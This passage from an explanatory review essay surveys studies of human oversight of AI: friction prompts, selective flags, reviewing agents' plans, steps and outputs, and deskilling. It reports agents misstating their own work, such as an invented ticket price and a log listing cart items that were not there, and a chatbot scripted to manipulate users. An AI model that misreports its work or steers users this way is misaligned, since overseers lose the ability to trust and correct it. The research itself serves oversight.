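Changing how the AI words its advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health emergency. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Recommendations from a biased system made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When descriptive flags, such as a note about the risk of violence, replaced the recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flags add no extra step for the user.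 But people may have given them less weight than recommendations, which helps only when their own judgment is better than the AI's.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own test of forced reflection, with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer people, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning when it detected steering.

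Participants without any protection followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. With only about 30 people in each condition, the experiment can't show that writing a response weakened the warning, but it gives designers no reason to require one. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a required response.

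Results for other designs are mixed too. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that interventions, which were not limited to forcing, helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

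The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a much larger test, in which 3,793 adults faced scenarios designed to trigger four common biases. Each received no AI advice, advice on request, advice by default, or advice that encouraged reflection. The team concluded that AI can reduce bias, but that its effect depends on the design and the bias. A company therefore can't assume that a forcing step that worked for another task will work for its own.

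Any benefit may also fade with repetition, as it does with security warnings. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes "friction fatigue". One participant copied the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, but still rejected friction outright. If repetition halved the gain in the meal experiment and left the loss unchanged, the break-even error rate would rise from 21% to about 34%.

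Users' dislike of friction may matter less where the stakes are high. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva expects people to stop using demanding systems when decisions are routine, but thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept the effort.

### Adding friction only to some decisions

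A designer can avoid most of these losses and delays with selective friction, which interrupts people only on certain decisions. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a flag marks 40 of the decisions, including 12 of the errors. The flagged decisions have an error rate of 30%, above the break-even point of 21%. At the rates in the meal experiment, forcing people to think about those 40 would gain about 2.3 right answers and lose 1.4, while forcing them to think about all 1,000 would gain 3.8 and lose 49. With a 30-second wait per decision, the total delay would fall from more than eight hours to 20 minutes.

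People would still fail to correct most of the 12 flagged errors, and the eight unflagged errors would get no extra attention. The advantage also depends entirely on how well the flag identifies errors, since 40 decisions chosen at random would contain fewer than one error on average.

Buçinca and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how well selective help can work when the system has information about which advice is wrong. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of earlier choices, to decide when each person should see a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button to request advice, or nothing. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with this system than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, participants low in need for cognition were right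 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

However, the researchers gave the system data on whether the AI was right on each question, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The system mostly learned to withhold incorrect advice. A real product with that information could correct the advice instead, so these results are better read as an upper limit on what selective help could achieve.

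Even a system that detects its own errors almost perfectly can affect people in unexpected ways. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in scenarios based on real hospital cases. An AI estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the researchers hid all the wrong estimates and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

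| On conditions the AI got wrong or withheld | No AI | AI's estimate visible | Estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to give a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the estimates brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. Some may have taken a blank to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients. A flag that prompts a second look might avoid this problem, but designers would have to test it by counting cases of both unnecessary treatment and undertreatment.

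### Choosing when to interrupt

A real system can't check its advice against the right answer, so it needs some other signal. Its own uncertainty is the obvious candidate. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a design that always shows the AI's prediction but adds a yellow flag when the AI is unsure. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as entropy:

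*entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both answers a 50% chance. A threshold of 0.7, for example, would flag every prediction with a probability between about 19% and 81%. The flags are informative only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the loans the model gives an 80% chance of repayment are repaid. Even then, the flags miss any error the model makes confidently, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out.

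A lender's model may also be less sure about applicants from groups that its data cover poorly, perhaps because lenders used to turn them away. Those applicants would trigger more flags and might wait longer for a decision, so the friction would also burden people who never use the AI. Sargeant and colleagues argue that UK law favours flagging uncertain predictions over withholding them, but they are unsure how flags affect the quality of decisions.

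Disagreement between the person and the AI is another possible trigger. But the system can observe it only after the person answers, and by then the person has spent most of the time that selective friction is supposed to save. A system could predict disagreement instead. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested this where a language model and a person could each score several aspects of a case. Choosing which aspects to send to people by predicted disagreement alone worked less well than also considering how much each aspect mattered to the outcome. For example, two reviewers may disagree sharply about a job applicant's writing style when style is a poor guide to how well the applicant would do the job.

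Forcing reflection only on high-stakes decisions avoids the need to predict when the AI is wrong. A company can decide in advance to require a question before anyone deletes customer data, but not before they delete a scratch file. The rule should cover decisions where a missed error is far worse than a needless refusal, and these must be rare enough that people don't get used to the question. The rule won't catch a serious error in a decision that looks minor, and the AI's advice will still be right in most of the cases where people are interrupted.

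### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive test would measure both kinds of mistake, and the time spent, in people's ordinary work. Jabbour and colleagues want studies in real clinical settings, where pressure may change how much doctors rely on AI. Chen and Gero want longer and more natural tests of friction. An insurance office that uses AI to recommend whether to pay claims would be a good place to start, because auditors could establish the right answer and correct mistakes before any money was paid.

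The office could randomly assign its staff to four groups for three months. The first would see the AI's recommendations as usual, and the second would also have to answer a question before every decision. The third would get the question only on claims that a rule had flagged as costly or uncertain. The fourth would get it just as often but on randomly chosen claims, to test whether the rule works better than chance. The question could be about an assumption behind the recommendation, since that kind of question worked best in the experiment on AI plans.

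The researchers would keep the AI's error rate near normal, because staff who met an error in every fourth claim would soon learn to look for them. With 40 people in each group and 50 claims per person each day, a 2% error rate would give each group about 200 wrong recommendations a week. That should be enough to show whether a gain as large as the 19 points in the meal experiment appeared and lasted. Auditors would also count the right recommendations that staff rejected, and the office would record the time spent on each claim.

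Before the trial, the office would set a price on a wrongly paid claim, a wrongly refused claim and an hour of staff time. Forced reflection would repay its cost if, in the final month, the errors it prevented would have cost more than the staff time it took and the errors it caused by leading people to reject good advice.

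## Can people find errors in long work done by agents?

In the insurance trial proposed above, an auditor could mark each recommendation right or wrong. An agent's work is harder to mark because it may contain dozens of decisions, and a mistake in one can carry over into the rest. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it has only about a 67% chance of getting all 20 right. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a case in which an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote an access check that "allows the people it should block." Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps.

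A developer who has stopped reading will miss an error like that, but it is less obvious how often one who is looking for it would find it. The developer could review the agent's plan before work starts, follow its steps as it works, or examine the finished product. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes all three practices, as well as setting limits on the agent in advance.

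### A web agent at the aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent shows a trace, which is a record of its plan, steps and stated reasons, along with screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers.

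In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two. The participant believed the log, and a reviewer who reads only the log can't catch this kind of error.

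Some of the errors mattered little to the people who let them through. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. The right answer to the aquarium task also depended on details it didn't specify, such as which day's prices to use.

### Three displays and a checklist

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in the second study. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct:

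| Display | What it showed | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

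People did best with the specification but also took longest. Each display had its own three questions, so some of the difference may come from how hard the questions were.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full trace, and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 seconds with the original.

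Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The two extra correct judgments were about right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old design. With 24 wrong answers per design, the study could reliably detect only an improvement of at least about 40 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from the checklist.

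When people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true rise could be close to zero. The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

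### Why a sensible process misleads

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

An agent can follow a sensible process and still get the answer wrong. To compare aquarium tickets with passes, for example, it should open the website, find the ticket prices, multiply them by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A run can fit that description even if the agent made up the child's price. Suppose that 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should then lower the estimated chance of an error only from 30% to about 28%.

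Summaries make errors harder to find because they keep the general approach and leave out the details that contain the error. Reviewers also struggled when a display separated the answer from the process, and some found errors by following the process. One participant realised that the agent was supposed to use reviews by parents but had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Traces are least helpful for finding what the agent left out. A participant in the third study could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. The reasons in a trace can also be misleading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that an AI's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

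### Code that passes its tests

Errors should be easier to find in software because reviewers can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

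Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the reviewers.

Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

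Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. To find work that needs a second look, a team might therefore ask reviewers how carefully they checked it instead of how sure they are.

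In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That suggests a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. However, those 11 cases come from just six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

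They improved more after seeing how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. The rise may be due partly to practice and partly to the feedback.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that they need to supervise the work as it happens. The experiments with finished work support the first claim. The second also requires evidence that people do better when they step in earlier.

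### Reviewing the plan

Plans look like a promising place to start checking for errors, because they are short and users of Anthropic's coding agent reject them far more often than single commands. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about a plan help people find its flaws. Their 214 participants, in Britain and the United States, each reviewed five AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

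One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

People who answered the assumptions question overrelied on flawed work the least, and those who answered the what-if question overrelied the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three groups that answered questions differed significantly from the control group. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". The results are a reason to prefer the assumptions question to the what-if question,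 but they don't establish that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

A further analysis, which adjusted for participants' traits and the task, adds to the doubt because it contradicts two of the unadjusted results. It put accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% in the control group, while unadjusted accuracy was higher with the question. It also found that people did better, not worse, on tasks with errors. The researchers describe the two analyses as consistent, so they may have swapped the outcome labels in one of them.

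Twelve people tried the questions in separate interviews, which suggest how the questions might help. Five had gone straight to the draft, and after seeing the questions, people went back to steps they hadn't examined. One participant then noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source document.

Letting people edit an agent's plan can do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the plans were flawed, but only 3% to 27% of people distrusted them, depending on the task and the group.

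That figure overstates how gullible people were. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but the agent, working alone from an imperfect plan, still completed the credit-card task correctly 78% of the time. Some flaws were also technical. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent failed every time without edits, and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when people could edit the plan.

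Editing made all three good plans worse on average. In the alarm task, which began with a correct plan, the success rate was about 92% when people couldn't edit the plan and 78% when they could. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and newer agents should produce fewer flawed plans, which would give people more chances to make good ones worse.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. For a trip to Japan, the agent started with a correct plan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it acted alone and in 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions. This was the only task where involving people in the steps clearly helped.

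### Watching the steps

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised an agent as it worked. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other half. They could let a recording run to approve the agent's actions or skip it to object.

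The researchers report that supervision improved avoidance on 14 of the 16 sites, but their detailed results show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. With only about 11 people per site in each condition, one person could account for several of these differences. Participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, whereas someone who stops a real purchase has to start again.

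Some of the improvement came from the agent. On its own, Operator had avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five, supervisors still let the manipulation succeed nearly half of the time, compared with about two-thirds for people working alone.

Supervisors also noticed less of what was on the page. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen.

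Checking an agent's work at checkpoints is less tiring than watching it continuously. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people tried an agent that asked for confirmation at selected steps and one that asked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the total time, especially when the agent made a mistake early, and 81% of participants preferred them. When people learned of an error only at the end, they struggled to work out which step had caused it. But a checkpoint saves this time only if the person notices the error there.

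Software teams differ in how closely they follow an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed practitioners reviewed changes step by step, and interviewees tended to follow the agent less closely as they became more confident in it. The study also found that the agent's displayed reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it. More checkpoints would shorten each stretch of work but would also bring back the repetition that dulled people's responses to approval prompts.

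### Where a reviewer should look

The aquarium task illustrates what a reviewer could find at each point:

| What the person reviews | An error they could catch | An error they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | It doesn't ask whether the family lives in Washington State, which affects the price | The agent later invents a child's ticket price |
| The steps | The agent fails to find the child's price and estimates it | The agent never opens a page that lists the price |
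| The finished answer | The total doesn't match the official prices | The total is right for non-residents, but the family lives in the state |

Only two of the 12 participants noticed the agent's assumption about residency. The agent prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. If the agent listed its assumptions with its answer, people would depend less on luck to notice them.

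The most useful evidence for checking finished work is evidence the agent didn't select, such as an aquarium's own price page or a test written from the original requirements. Checking against it takes more work than reading the agent's trace, but a reviewer who reads only the trace is relying on the agent's account of the work. The steps most worth reviewing seem to be those where the agent has had to guess or is about to do something irreversible.

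No experiment described here compares the three kinds of review on the same work. A software company could run one by planting errors in copies of jobs its agents had completed, then randomly assigning each job to one of three groups of developers, who would review the plan, a few checkpoints or the finished code. A fourth group could review the finished code along with tests written by someone who hadn't seen it. All four groups should have the same total time per job so that none has the advantage of a longer review.

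The planted errors should match the agent's real failures. Ghosh and colleagues put all of theirs in the plan, which would favour plan review in this kind of comparison. Most jobs should be sound, so that the company can also count how often reviewers reject or damage good work, as participants in He's study did. The company would need about 170 flawed jobs per group to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of errors caught. If one job in ten were flawed, 40 developers per group, each reviewing two jobs a day, could reach that number in about a month.

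The company should also record how confident developers are in the work they approve. A display that raises their confidence without helping them catch more errors could do harm, because they would be less likely to recheck the work.

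## Does habitual use erode the skill that checking needs?

Finding a hidden defect in an agent's code takes skill as well as time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more defects than beginners did. If people lose this skill because AI does the work, or never acquire it, their checking will get worse however good the interface is. An employer could gain speed this year and later face errors that nobody on the staff can recognise.

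People who rely on AI may fail to learn a new skill, lose one they already had, or give up sooner when they have to work without help. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

### Failing to learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the first claim with 52 people, mostly freelance or professional software developers. All wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half had an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

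Developers who used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. But it helped people finish, as all 26 developers who had it completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Developers without the assistant had practised this more. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, some of which made them work out how Trio behaves, while developers with the assistant ran into a median of one.

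Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
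| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

Developers in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But the 86% comes from two people. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in Trio.

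People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz. Extra effort seems to help people learn only when it goes into understanding the answer, so adding friction that only slows people down may not help.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar loss among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had a plain chatbot and some had a tutor, built on the same model, that gave hints without giving away the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. The researchers' earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives estimates that work out as follows:

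| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot harmed learning mainly because students used it as a "crutch" by asking it for solutions. It gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might also have taught students wrong methods. But they did not do significantly worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems where its reasoning failed more often.

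The hints may not have prevented the loss on their own, because teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and notes on common mistakes. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better in the exam than those who had used books.

Students also misjudged the effect on themselves. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Asking trainees is therefore unlikely to reveal whether AI is harming their skills, so an employer who wants to know will have to test them.

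### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence for the second claim, often called deskilling, comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. The centres used it on some days and switched it off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

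In the three months before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true drop could be anywhere from about two to ten percentage points.

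Detection fell after the software arrived, but the study can't show that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for polyps, so they couldn't tell whether busier doctors had hurried.

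Two other figures make lost skill a less convincing explanation. When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload could lower the rates both with and without the software. The doctors also performed almost half of the later procedures without the software, so they were still getting plenty of practice. If the software did cause the fall, it may have made them less attentive when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

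A follow-up in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

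| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise and is consistent with a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

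Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the software is removed. That would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying ability, but hospitals usually keep AI once they adopt it, so the Polish doctors' situation is closer to ordinary use. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

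In medicine, the evidence for lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested the third claim in three experiments that recruited 1,222 people online. Some participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions with an AI assistant that already had the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave these participants three more problems to do alone. Others worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip a problem without penalty.

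| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people beforehand. Both gaps shrank, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

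Skipping a problem probably depends partly on ability, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of persistence that doesn't. People who had let the AI do the earlier problems had practised less, so they would find the last three harder and have more reason to skip them. Some may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. Since payment didn't depend on right answers, the experiments can't show whether people would give up as easily on work that mattered to them.

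How people used the assistant seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers. Those people later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. People who used it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't establish cause.

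If the effect lasts, it would matter for checking, which is often slow. But Liu and colleagues tested people right after about 15 minutes of work, and acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours or build up over months.

### Tutors and study modes

If asking for answers does the damage, an obvious remedy is an AI that withholds answers. The largest test of AI teaching tools, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. Instructors built their own tools, many of which questioned students about their reasoning. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools first and which would wait a term.

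The tools raised scores in exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial also can't show which tools worked, because the typical class combined several, such as practice questions, simulations and help with finding course material. One instructor repeatedly rewrote a chatbot's instructions, but it still answered the discussion questions.

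Students may tolerate questioning better than the research on friction suggests. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), tutoring by questions took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for answers or explanations. Yet learners found it less burdensome than explanations alone, especially if they had started with lower scores. The question-and-answer format may have made the time feel useful, unlike a blurred reply or a 30-second wait.

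Commercial study modes take a similar approach. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's Study Mode and a learning mode in Claude Code, but none of these experiments tested either one. Users can also switch these modes off, and may do so even when they expect an exam without AI. The Turkish students' exams counted towards their grades, and many still asked the plain chatbot for solutions.

A short test may also miss a tutor's later effects. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared a tutor that asked programming students to reflect with one that helped them write better prompts. The differences emerged over time rather than during the guided sessions, though the sample was small. Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic and call such tools "band-aids", because an AI that just gives the answer is always available.

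### Unassisted work and planted errors

Employers can also schedule regular work without AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot to keep up their flying skills. The extra time this takes depends on how much time AI saves. If a task takes a developer one hour with an agent and two without, doing one task in ten without the agent raises the total for ten tasks from 10 hours to 11.

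That may be a reasonable trade-off, but it is unclear how much unassisted work people need. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were working without AI almost half of the time. If inattention was the cause, more practice would not have solved the problem. Unassisted work is probably more useful for trainees, who still need to encounter and fix errors themselves. It also lets the employer see what people can do without AI.

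Some people will use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in the second, about 25% did despite stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to stop this. An employer might prefer to run unassisted sessions as supervised training.

Planted errors test checking more directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into AI advice and see whether staff notice, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails. For example, a teaching hospital could instruct a chatbot to give medical students a convincing but wrong diagnosis. Anyone who failed to report it would get a warning, then training if it happened again.

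A drill can do harm if nobody stops the bad advice in time. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and would never run them on live systems that control nuclear weapons. They also warn that staff may become anxious, switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, or start rejecting good advice. Organizations that run drills should therefore also count how often people reject correct answers.

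Hunter and colleagues propose drills but do not test whether they work. There is some reason for optimism, because drills would show people how well they had done, and Dissanayake's programmers fixed more defects after getting that kind of feedback on their earlier solutions.

A person who fails a drill may not have looked for the mistake, or may have looked without knowing enough to see it. Suppose a junior doctor in a drill approves an AI-written email that recommends the wrong dose. To find out whether habit or lost skill is the problem, the hospital could later ask the same doctor to work out the dose for a similar patient without AI. A doctor who gets it right probably needs more time or fewer emails to check, while one who gets it wrong needs teaching.

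### Which skills checking still requires

One reply is that people have always let some skills go. Few accountants do long division by hand, and their clients are no worse off. If AI does a task better than people, and another program checks the work better than people can, an employer may have little reason to preserve the human skill. This argument is strong where adding a person makes the result worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average for tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone.

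Shen and Tamkin accept part of the argument. They expect remembering the exact syntax of a command to matter less, and left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They tested three skills that they think people still need to supervise AI-written code:

- reading code well enough to understand what it does
- debugging, which includes working out why the code fails
- understanding the concepts behind a library, in order to judge whether the design suits it

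AI users were furthest behind in debugging, one of the skills that checking needs most. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is exploratory.

Outside software, the equivalent skill is knowing a subject well enough to notice a wrong claim or a missing step. A lawyer doesn't have to remember every citation but still has to recognise when a contract lacks a clause the client needs. In Lee and colleagues' survey, some workers said they didn't examine AI output critically because they knew too little to improve it.

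It is harder to say whether people can learn to check work they have never done. Liu and colleagues argue that people may still need a skill machines can perform in order to learn other skills, as they need fractions to learn algebra. The seven developers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, but they also wrote code and fixed their own errors, so their results don't show that someone could learn to debug just by reading an agent's work. Bainbridge's operators had run their plants by hand before automation, whereas a trainee who starts with an agent may never get the experience of doing the work themselves.

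### The missing long-term study

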